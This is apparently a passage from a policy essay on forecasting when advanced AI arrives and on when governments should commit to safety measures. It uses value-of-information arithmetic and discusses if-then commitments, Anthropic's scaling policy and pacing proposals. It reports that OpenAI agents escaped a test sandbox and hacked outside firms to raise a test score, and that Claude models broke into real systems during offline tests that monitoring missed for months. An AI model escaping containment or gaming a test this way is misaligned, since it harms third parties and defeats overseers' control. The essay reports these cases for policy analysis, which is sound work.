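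For the last row, the forecasters applied Bayes' rule almost literally. They discarded the August runs that did not match the new evidence and took the dates from the rest. Adding a second condition, that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May, made the dates somewhat later because most of the remaining runs had a larger speedup.

This filtering has two weaknesses. Fewer than 4% of the runs reached 1.7, so the result depends on extreme runs of a model that its authors now suspect is wrong. It also treats 1.7 as exact, although METR's range is wide.

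A rough calculation shows how much the second weakness could matter. Suppose the August forecast for the speed-up was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1.25 and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of the excess over 1 changes METR's range of 1.3 to 3 to about 1.2 to 2.6. If that is an 80% interval, combining it with the August forecast gives a best estimate of about 1.4. A forecaster who trusted the August model should have concluded that METR's central figure was probably too high, and moved the dates by less. However, the surprise is also a reason to trust the August model less, and the team seems to have treated it as one.

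### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within about two weeks. His first argument in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. Many people with late forecasts expect AI to master AI research and then stall, because data is harder to collect in other fields. METR examined only AI research, so its findings should not change their minds about that step. This is a good objection to the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI, but it does not affect the forecast of SAR in 2027.

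He also questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. He thinks Anthropic gave its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments, which would reduce AI's share. In Greenblatt's model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no further help from AI.

The sharpest disagreement is over how much faster individual researchers now work. Cotra argues that they must be working much faster. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need experiments, which don't speed up when they do. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Because the easier discoveries are made first, Cotra thinks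 keeping up the new pace may now require a speed-up of around ten times. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 12 times in informal polls.

Tadepalli considers such figures implausible. He applies the earlier formula that combines labour and experimental compute to a sevenfold speed-up. Multiplying labour by seven multiplies progress by 2.9, and Anthropic would have to lose 91% of its experimental compute to cancel that gain. He doubts that its researchers would accept such a trade. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 30% of the team's compute to keep the latest AI, which implies that AI speeds up labour by about 1.3 times and overall progress by 1.10 to 1.12 times.

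The OpenAI comparison understates the effect because the survey asked researchers to compare the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher than 1.3, but the emoji polls at Anthropic are poor evidence for a figure of 12, and people may well best remember the tasks on which AI helped most. The forecast dates depend on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused most of it, better AI should bring more acceleration, but if much of it came from a one-off increase in experimental computing power, the pace could level off.

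Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose latest models have caught up in public comparisons even though its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. That suggests factors besides research automation still matter a lot to which company leads. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress inside Anthropic, because Anthropic's best models remain private.

Other responses fall between these views. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months.

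### Surprising, inconclusive and still narrowing

METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project and is clearly inconclusive, since well-informed people disagree about both its size and its cause. These are the conditions for disconcerting learning, but the evidence pointed towards the short tail of the forecast, so it probably narrowed the forecast even though it left the underlying question more open.

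Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a fast account, in which SAR arrives around 2028 with a standard deviation of nine months, and 80% to a slow one, centred on 2036 with a standard deviation of eight years. The forecaster then sees a result that had a 9% chance under the fast account and 2% under the slow one. The result is quite surprising, since its overall chance was 3.4%. It raises the probability of the fast account to 53%, so the forecaster is almost evenly split between the two. Yet the standard deviation of the overall forecast falls from 7.8 years to 6.8, because the fast account, now more probable, gives a much narrower range of dates.

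If the forecaster had instead started with 80% on the fast account and seen an equally surprising result in favour of the slow one, the forecast would have widened, with its standard deviation rising from 4.8 years to 7.1.

A narrower forecast can still make a planner less certain about whether AI will arrive by a particular date. Lifland's August dates imply roughly a one in five chance of AC before 2028, and a smaller chance of TED-AI, which comes later. By November, everyone on the team gave TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no question, p(1 − p), is at most 0.16 when the chance is 20% or less and at least about 0.23 when it is between 35% and 65%, so a planner who only needed to know whether TED-AI would arrive before 2028 had become less sure.

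The November forecasts also make non-arrival much more informative. If a milestone with a 55% chance of arriving in some period fails to arrive, the forecast's variance can more than double, whereas it could rise by at most 11% when the chance was 10%. If 2027 ends without a SAR, the team will have to move its dates later, and readers can then see whether the forecasts widen as the reply predicted.

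## Whether to wait a year before committing to a safety measure

Evidence about AI arrival dates should be unusually strong in 2027, because several forecasters expect a major milestone before the year ends. A government considering an expensive safety measure might therefore prefer to decide in December 2027 instead of now. Whether it should wait depends on what it would do differently after seeing the evidence and how much protection it would lose by starting a year late. It can't judge either of these well from how much it expects the forecast to narrow.

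### What a year's evidence is worth

Suppose a dangerous milestone has a 30% chance of arriving early, in about two years, and would do 100 units of harm without a safety measure. The measure costs 25 units and prevents all of that harm if it starts now. A late arrival does no harm, because the government will have had time for other preparations. Doing nothing leads to 30 units of harm on average, which is more than the measure costs, so a government that could never learn more should adopt the measure at once.

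*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) defines the expected value of perfect information as the expected benefit of removing all uncertainty before deciding. A government that knew when AI would arrive would pay the 25 units only if arrival were early. Its expected cost would be 7.5 units, so perfect information is worth 17.5 units, which is the most any real evidence could be worth.

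The expected value of sample information is the same gain for an imperfect source of evidence. Suppose a year of test results and company data would raise an alarm in 80% of cases where AI arrives early and 20% of cases where it arrives late. The overall chance of an alarm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. An alarm raises the chance of early arrival to 63%, and a year without one lowers it to 10%.

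The government then adopts the measure only after an alarm, at an expected cost of 0.38 × 25, or 9.5. There is also a 6% chance that the year is quiet and the milestone still arrives early, which adds 6 to the expected cost. The total is 15.5, so the evidence is worth 9.5, as long as the delay itself does no damage.

Evidence has value only if some possible result would change the decision. The same year of data is worth 0.2 if the measure costs 10. It is worth nothing if the measure costs less than 9.7, because the government would adopt it even after a quiet year, or more than 63, because the government would reject it even after an alarm. Chávez and Henrion point out that an uncertain quantity can strongly affect the outcome without changing the best decision.

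The values of separate pieces of evidence also can't simply be added together. If the measure costs 9, one indicator like this is worth nothing, but two independent ones are together worth 2.9, because two quiet readings would be enough to make the government drop the measure.

Whether a result widens or narrows the forecast is a poor guide to its value. If p is the probability that the milestone will arrive early, uncertainty about early arrival can be measured by p(1 − p). This is 0.21 today, and it rises to 0.23 after an alarm or falls to 0.09 after a quiet year. If the safety measure costs 40 units, the government would not adopt it today. An alarm makes the government slightly less certain but leads it to adopt the measure, which saves 23 units on average. A quiet year removes more than half of the uncertainty but has no value, because the government would not have adopted the measure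 anyway.

These figures treat a unit of harm as equally bad whether the measure or a catastrophe causes it. A government that especially dreads catastrophe should count the 100 units of harm as more than 100, which makes acting now more attractive. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes several definitions of the value of information, including the expected gain in utility and the highest price worth paying for the information, which can give different answers once attitudes to risk matter.

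### Free evidence and the price of delay

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a consistent decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, restates the proof. Number the available acts j and the possible results k. Let f(j,k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j after that result. Then

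Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

A decision-maker who sees the evidence first can pick the best act for each result, while one who commits in advance must pick a single act. The expected value of choosing after seeing the evidence can't be lower, because the decision-maker can still ignore the evidence and pick the same act every time. The two expected values are equal only if one act is best whatever the evidence.

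Torsell found a forerunner of this argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version in an unpublished note. Good limited the argument to evidence that takes almost no resources to gather.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, states the proof's other assumptions. One is that gathering the evidence doesn't change the situation. Skyrms's example of a violation is a film comedy in which a man guarding a match strikes it to make sure that it is dry. Another is that the same acts are still available afterwards. Waiting breaks this assumption, because a safety measure that starts in December 2027 is a different act from one that starts today, and may protect people less. Good's theorem is therefore a reason to read next year's evidence, but not to postpone a decision until then.

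Other people's reactions can also break the guarantee. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra information can lower expected utility in strategic settings, where a party's actions change the probabilities of the states it faces. If AI companies knew that a government would act only after an alarm, they might keep worrying results private or hurry to finish before the rules took effect.

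Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for people who use ranges of probabilities, as the hidden-coin puzzle suggested. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), the guarantee does hold for a single decision if the decision-maker can commit in advance to a policy that ignores the evidence.

### What a late start loses

So far, the worked example assumes that a measure adopted a year from now works as well as one adopted now. In the last row of this table, the delayed measure prevents only half of the harm.

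| Expected cost | Measure costs 10 | Measure costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 30 | 30 |
| Adopt now | 10 | 25 |
| Wait, late start loses no protection | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| Wait, late start loses half the protection | 21.8 | 27.5 |

There is a 24% chance that an alarm sounds and the milestone then arrives early. In that case, a measure that has lost half its protection lets through 50 units of harm, which adds 12 units to the expected harm from waiting.

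For the cheap measure, waiting a year saves at most 0.2, but it is 11.8 worse than committing now if the delay halves the protection. Waiting stops being worthwhile if a late start loses as little as 1% of the protection. Waiting is easier to justify for the expensive measure, where it breaks even when a late start loses about 40% of the protection.

Better evidence would change this less than one might expect. If the year's data were certain to show whether the measures were necessary, the break-even loss would rise from 40% to 58% for the expensive measure and to 23% for the cheap one. A government that expects to lose a quarter of the protection by waiting should therefore still adopt the cheap measure now.

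The starting probability matters more. At a 50% chance of early arrival, waiting to adopt the expensive measure is better than adopting it now only if a late start loses less than about 6% of the protection. That 50% is within the range that the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave in November for TED-AI before 2028. At a 10% chance, the government would not adopt the measure today anyway, so it loses nothing by watching for an alarm.

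Chemical regulators face a similar choice whenever they commission a toxicity test. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) separate the value a test's results would have if they were available immediately from what is lost by waiting for them. They compare two tests for a hypothetical chemical in an environment of 350 million people. One takes a year and costs $5,000, while the other takes five years and costs $5 million but leaves much less uncertainty.

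Hagiwara and colleagues first considered a regulator who acts only when nearly sure that the risk exceeds a set limit. If both tests gave immediate results, the thorough one would be worth more to this regulator, at $36.7 billion against $31.4 billion. With the delays included, the quick test was worth more, at $28.9 billion against $23.1 billion. But when the regulator started with less uncertainty, the quick test was less likely to settle whether to act, and the thorough one was worth the wait.

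A second regulator weighs costs against benefits and can act without any test. Waiting five years for the thorough test left it about $2.3 billion worse off than deciding at once. The first regulator never loses by waiting, but only because its rule forbids acting under uncertainty. A government that treats uncertainty as a reason to do nothing makes the same mistake. It would compare the cost of waiting, 27.5 in the table, with the cost of inaction, 30, and conclude that waiting is worthwhile, although adopting the measure now costs only 25.

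The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used this kind of analysis to compare a quick new chemical assessment with traditional ones. The agency found that the quick one was most often preferable under the conditions it considered (EPA, 2023), although it was evaluating its own product.

### Early warnings leave little time

If we add dates to the worked decision, we can see when its evidence narrows the forecast. Suppose that in early worlds the milestone arrives about two years from now on average, with a standard deviation of six months. In late worlds, the mean is 15 years from now and the standard deviation is 12 years.

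| | Chance of this result | Chance of early arrival | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | | 30% | 11.7 |
| After an alarm | 38% | 63% | 9.6 |
| After a quiet year | 62% | 10% | 12.0 |

The variance falls by 8% on average, and a consistent forecaster should expect some fall. All of it comes from the alarm, because a quiet year widens the forecast. But if the milestone is two years away, an alarm at the end of the first year leaves only one year to write rules, hire staff and start the measure. After a quiet year, more than a decade probably remains before the milestone.

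For the measure that costs 25, all the losses from waiting come from the result that narrows the forecast, and all the gains come from the result that widens it. If a late start loses half the protection, the chance of an alarm adds 12 units to the cost of waiting compared with acting now, while the chance of a quiet year saves 9.5. The widening result is useful because it allows the government to skip a measure that it probably doesn't need.

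The average narrowing therefore overstates the benefit of waiting. It includes the full reduction in variance from an alarm, even when the government can no longer do much in response. For the measure that costs 40, waiting is worth 8.8 if starting late loses none of the protection, but nothing if it loses more than about 37%. The average narrowing is 8% in both cases.

The average also includes the case where the milestone arrives during the year, which would make it too late to prepare. For a forecaster who gives a constant 10% chance of arrival each year, the whole expected fall in variance comes from that case.

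News of late arrival can narrow a forecast. If the late dates had a standard deviation of five years instead of 12, either result would narrow it, a quiet year more than an alarm. But an alarm would still leave only a year, so the timing problem does not depend on the shape of the right tail.

### Irreversible costs and irreversible harm

Economists have a well-known argument for delaying irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied it to the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A government that preserves a valley today can still dam it later, but it cannot recreate the valley after building the dam. A government that expects to learn more about the value of wilderness can use that knowledge only if the valley is still there. This gives preservation an extra value,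 which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates this to work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on business investment. A company may do well to postpone building a factory it expects to be profitable, because it can't get its money back if demand turns out to be weak.

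A safety measure can resemble the dam or the factory. In the worked decision, acting now costs the government 25 units, which it never recovers. If a late start loses half the protection, waiting without learning anything would cost 30, because the weakened measure would no longer be worth buying. Waiting and using the new evidence would cost 27.5. The difference of 2.5 is the quasi-option value, which is positive, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. The government should still act now, because waiting costs more than 25 even with the evidence.

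Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the government's case, the value of information is zero because acting now is best whether or not evidence is coming. Hanemann adds that some conclusions change when the choice is a matter of degree, as regulation usually is.

The argument supports acting sooner when delay causes the permanent damage. If a government lets pollution destroy an ecosystem while it studies the problem, it may learn that the ecosystem was valuable too late to save it. The OECD notes that both the costs of a policy and the benefits lost without it may be irreversible. Money spent on specialised fishing boats is hard to recover, for example, and so is a collapsed fish stock. With AI, a company can't recall a model once the public has downloaded it,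 and a catastrophe could be permanent.

To compare the two kinds of irreversibility, suppose the government adopts the expensive measure now but can drop it after a quiet year and recover part of the cost. If it recovers 15 of the 25 units, the expected cost of acting now falls from 25 to 21.7, and waiting is worthwhile only if a late start loses less than 26% of the protection, down from 40%. If it could recover all 25, acting now would cost 15.5. Waiting costs that much even when a late start loses no protection, so it could never be the better choice.

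Irreversibility favours waiting only to the extent that the measure's harms are harder to undo than the harms of delay. Governments can partly undo many of the harms of regulation by repealing rules and reassigning staff. But agencies and the industries that grow up around them often outlast their purpose, and a cancelled research project may never restart, so estimates of how much can be undone should allow for both.

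Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives over time whether or not the land is developed, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. The assumption is roughly true of benchmark results, which will appear whatever a government does about safety. But people learn much of what a government needs to know about the measure, such as what compliance costs and whether inspectors can find problems, mostly by trying it, so waiting also postpones that learning.

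### Ord's case against waiting

Toby Ord accepts that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but he thinks it would be a mistake to wait for an answer. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until it arrives. By then, governments will have time only for hasty, blunt responses, so a government that waits until it is sure is in effect choosing them.

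Ord also objects to picking one convenient date from the credible range. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Robert Wiblin, he imagines a town near a volcano. Some experts think it might erupt within a year, and others think an eruption is ten or more years away. Earthworks to divert lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, so that it doesn't waste the time if the volcano stays quiet.

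He advises hedging by putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments do far too little of this, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much. A project that needs five years, such as a book, loses only a fifth of its expected value if there is a one in five chance that AI arrives first, so it may still be the best option for someone with an unusual opportunity. Individuals can each specialise in one arrival period, as long as the community covers all of them.

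The worked decision can also include a hedge like the evacuation plan. If the government spends 4 units now on preparations that reduce the loss caused by a late start from 50% to 10%, waiting costs 21.9 units in total, less than adopting the whole measure now, at 25, or waiting unprepared, at 27.5.

Ord is probably right that the uncertainty will not be resolved in time, but a government doesn't need it resolved. In the example, a quiet year leaves a 10% chance of early arrival and a slightly wider forecast, yet that year is enough to change the decision about an expensive measure. Ord's argument is therefore stronger against waiting for certainty than against waiting one year. Against a one-year delay, it depends mostly on the claim that late responses are blunt and ineffective. If that means they lose more than 40% of their protection, the example supports him.

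### The best case for waiting

Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but some of the best reasons for waiting come from his interview. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous. If progress is gradual, they will later be able to see the danger in the systems in front of them. Leaders who believe their own families are at risk may then agree to measures that look politically impossible now, including a treaty between the United States and China.

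Adopting a measure too early could also do harm. Ord acknowledges that a moratorium might provoke a backlash, let computing power accumulate, or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ends. He also notes that a long moratorium might instead come to seem normal and discourage investment.

Early measures may also aim at the wrong target. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies and the core technology may have changed completely, and safety advocates may have lost credibility because earlier warnings seemed wrong. The worked decision leaves out this risk because it assumes that the measure prevents all of the harm. The measure that costs 25 is worth adopting now only if today's version would prevent at least 83% of the harm, while the one that costs 10 needs to prevent only a third. Doubts about whether a measure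 works are therefore a much better reason to delay expensive measures than cheap ones.

Waiting also becomes more attractive if a year of research makes the measure cheaper. If waiting loses half the protection, it breaks even when the cost falls from 25 to about 18. AI itself might lower the cost. In another interview by Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra discusses AI companies' plan to switch much of their AI labour to alignment and security when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If this worked, safety research would be far more productive then than it is today. But the plan relies on AI that people do not yet trust, and no company has committed to redirecting a particular share of its AI labour. Competition could also make the plan hardest to carry out just when AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

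The case for waiting is strongest for measures that are expensive, hard to reverse and quick to start later, and that may not work. It is weak for cheap measures and for those that take years to build up, such as training specialists.

Every figure for waiting also assumes that the government will act when the alarm sounds. Good's theorem similarly requires the decision-maker to be certain of choosing the best act after seeing the evidence. If there is only an even chance that the government follows through, waiting to adopt the expensive measure breaks even when a late start loses 19% of the protection, instead of 40%. Real alarms are also less clear than the one in the example, as the dispute over METR's estimate for Anthropic showed. A government that had waited for such evidence could easily spend another year arguing about whether it had arrived.

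## Commitments that take effect when set evidence arrives

A government can settle much of that argument before the evidence comes in by deciding which results will count as an alarm and what it will do about each. This is preposterior analysis with a decision attached to every possible result.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays release, or even further development, until they are. One of Karnofsky's examples was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users could not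 easily get that help.

People who disagree about when an AI capability will arrive can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects it in 2060 should find the commitment easy to accept, because they don't expect the demanding part to begin for decades.

Anthropic adopted a policy like this, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023. Under a version from before 2026, the company could deploy a model that was well short of its capability thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime. This specifies the response fairly well but doesn't set a deadline for it.

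### One company's threshold in 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. A model reaches the lower one when it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one when it can dramatically accelerate progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions, which Cotra summarises. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Second, AI automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. The words "or expect" matter because a pace can be measured only over several months, so a threshold based on observation alone would always be triggered late.

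People disagree about whether Anthropic has met the threshold, even though the definition includes a number. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Both views are defensible because METR's central estimate of the acceleration is exactly the required factor of two, and its range extends well above and below that.

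Anthropic's commitments once a threshold is crossed are also less clear than they used to be. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that since February the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that this version dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his complaint and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defends the change as necessary flexibility.

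Amodei has a point, because a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. But a company that keeps its response flexible has committed mainly to holding a discussion when the evidence arrives. The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since its February report.

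### The pacing proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the effort. The company wrote, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that AI might at some point accelerate development so much that the world would need to pace it, but it did not say how much acceleration would be enough.

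A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. So a company can stop quickly when it wants to, but this pause came after the harm, and an if-then commitment is supposed to take effect before harm occurs.

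Amodei went further than the letter. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law in November. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators who work inside the company. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

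| Proposal | Committed now | What triggers action | Time for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | Safeguards against misuse, or a delay | A model can guide a novice to a weapon of mass destruction | Safeguards ready before release |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk reports and outside reviews | Progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | In 2026, one month to a report and nearly four to an outside review |
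| Amodei's wait | A delay before the new model assists research | A much stronger model | 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei's blocking power | Authority to stop a training run | A finding that the run is too risky | However long the government takes to decide |
| Open letter | Work on tools for slowing down | A later judgement that slowing down is necessary | Depends on the tools |

The risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would operate all the time, without a trigger, and supply the evidence for the other two measures.

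The wait becomes a stricter limit as research accelerates, and nobody has to forecast when that will happen. Amodei's critics have mostly overlooked this advantage. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build and no useful work happens during the wait. A wait of two to three months then lengthens the cycle to eight or nine months, which slows progress by 25–33%. If AI assistance cuts the build time to two months, the same wait lengthens the cycle to four or five months and slows progress by 50–60%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model.

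A wait of 60 to 90 days may not be long enough. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took 78 days, so a 60-day wait would have ended before the results were in, and a 90-day wait would have left 12 days to act on them.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of the November proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked after the September essay whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Calvin objects to details of an earlier draft bill from the company, which leaked in the autumn. In Calvin's reading, the bill would have overridden parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. The difficulty of blocking systems is the more serious objection for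 a trigger, because a blocking power is of little use if the government can't use it soon after the alarm is raised.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but it includes no test that an outsider could apply.

### What a trigger still needs from the forecast

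A law with a fixed starting date depends heavily on the arrival-date forecast. Going by the AI Futures Project's August medians for an Automated Coder, a law that takes effect in January 2029 would start 14 months too late on Kokotajlo's forecast and a year too early on Lifland's. A law that takes effect at a measured level of capability would start at the same stage of AI progress under either forecast. If AI doesn't reach that level until 2070, as the right tail of Lifland's forecast allows, the government pays only for monitoring until then. Evidence that widens the forecast by adding later dates is therefore a poor reason to change a capability trigger, though it could disrupt a fixed timetable.

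After the trigger is met, the government still has to prepare its response before capability reaches the dangerous level. If capability doubles every d months and the response takes L months, the trigger must be set at the dangerous level divided by 2^(L/d). In the table, the dangerous level is an 80% time horizon of 2,000 hours, which is Kokotajlo's threshold of one working year.

| Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 3 months | Trigger if the response takes 12 months |
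|---|---|---|
| Seven months | about 1,500 hours | about 600 hours |
| Four months | about 1,200 hours | 250 hours |
| Two months | about 700 hours | about 30 hours |

This calculation depends on the speed of progress but not on the arrival date. A 2,000-hour horizon is eight doublings away from an eight-hour one, so if each doubling could take two to seven months, the date could be 16 to 56 months off. A trigger at 250 hours leaves three doublings, or 6 to 21 months. By postponing the decision until fewer doublings remain, the government cuts the range from 40 months to 15 without learning anything new about AI.

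But six months is not enough for a response that takes a year. A cautious government would choose the 30-hour trigger, and would then act more than three years early if progress turned out to be slow. If measurement error could make the measured horizon half the true one, the trigger has to be one doubling lower still.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to bound the risk confidently over a period of months, because AI that improves itself could suddenly become far more capable. If that happens between the alarm and the response, a trigger that would leave a comfortable margin if past trends held may leave almost none.

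Choosing what to measure is also hard. A trigger based on time horizons is subject to the same disagreement that Kokotajlo and Lifland have over what an Automated Coder requires. Anthropic's threshold avoids this by measuring faster research directly, which is much closer to what people fear. But it gives less warning, because research is already speeding up by the time the threshold is met.

Preparation is the surest way to gain time. At four months per doubling, a government that shortens its response from 12 months to three can raise the trigger from 250 hours to about 1,200, and so avoid many false alarms. This is the best argument for the open letter, even without a defined trigger. Mowshowitz applies it to cooperation between companies and governments, which they can't improvise at the last moment. Political institutions are also slow, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

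### Missed alarms and late responses

In the worked decision about waiting a year, the alarm caught 80% of early arrivals. If the false-alarm rate stays at 20%, how far could that share fall before the government would do better to adopt the measure that costs 25 units immediately?

| Protection lost by starting late | Share of early arrivals the alarm must catch |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 10% | 44% |
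| 25% | 57% |
| 40% | 81% |
| 50% | Even 100% is not enough |

The two failures compound. A government that responds instantly can tolerate an alarm that misses most early arrivals, while one that loses half the protection to delay gains nothing even from a perfect alarm. If the slower government first spends 4 units on preparations that cut the loss from 50% to 10%, as in the earlier example, the alarm has to catch 64% of early arrivals.

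Nobody knows the corresponding figure for real assessments of AI risk, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of their quality. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

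That last doubt matters most for a trigger. Suppose such a method gives a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially put the chance of high risk at 10% should still put it at about 7% after seeing a "low" rating. And if the rating is correct mostly because the models are not yet capable enough, it will become outdated as they improve, even if nothing goes wrong with the safeguards.

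METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the previous report in May. It agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. The company's tests had become too easy for the model, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own agreement partly on evidence from after the model's release, including the absence of public reports that it had automated any key field.

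METR's repeated agreement with the ratings offers little reassurance, because as long as the risk really is low, a faulty check and a working one would give the same result.

Outside review helps most when it doesn't depend on the company's own account. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of dangers would together catch 84%. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weak arguments in it much more easily than missing facts. Anthropic could also veto their review, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

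With much better access, METR came closer to finding a missed alarm, because Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July. But its review didn't appear until November, 16 weeks later, which is enough time for capabilities to nearly double if they double every four months.

Anthropic's security incidents are clearer cases of late detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company disclosed three in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August, after gathering transcripts to share with METR. A search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. A 90-day wait that began with the January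 incident would have ended months before anyone knew about it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the August risk report also disclosed an unnoticed 11-month gap in one of the company's misuse filters.

### How much evidence should policy require?

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, called the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared or too late to prevent harm. The panel mentioned two approaches that could ease the dilemma: measures that take effect when new evidence of risk emerges, and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

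In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers argue for putting evidence first. They want governments to learn how much risk AI adds beyond existing tools, because rules based on a poor understanding of that risk may fail to address it. They call for more transparency from developers and better early detection, rather than simply waiting for evidence. They also want a plan that matches possible future conditions to policy responses, which is close to an if-then commitment.

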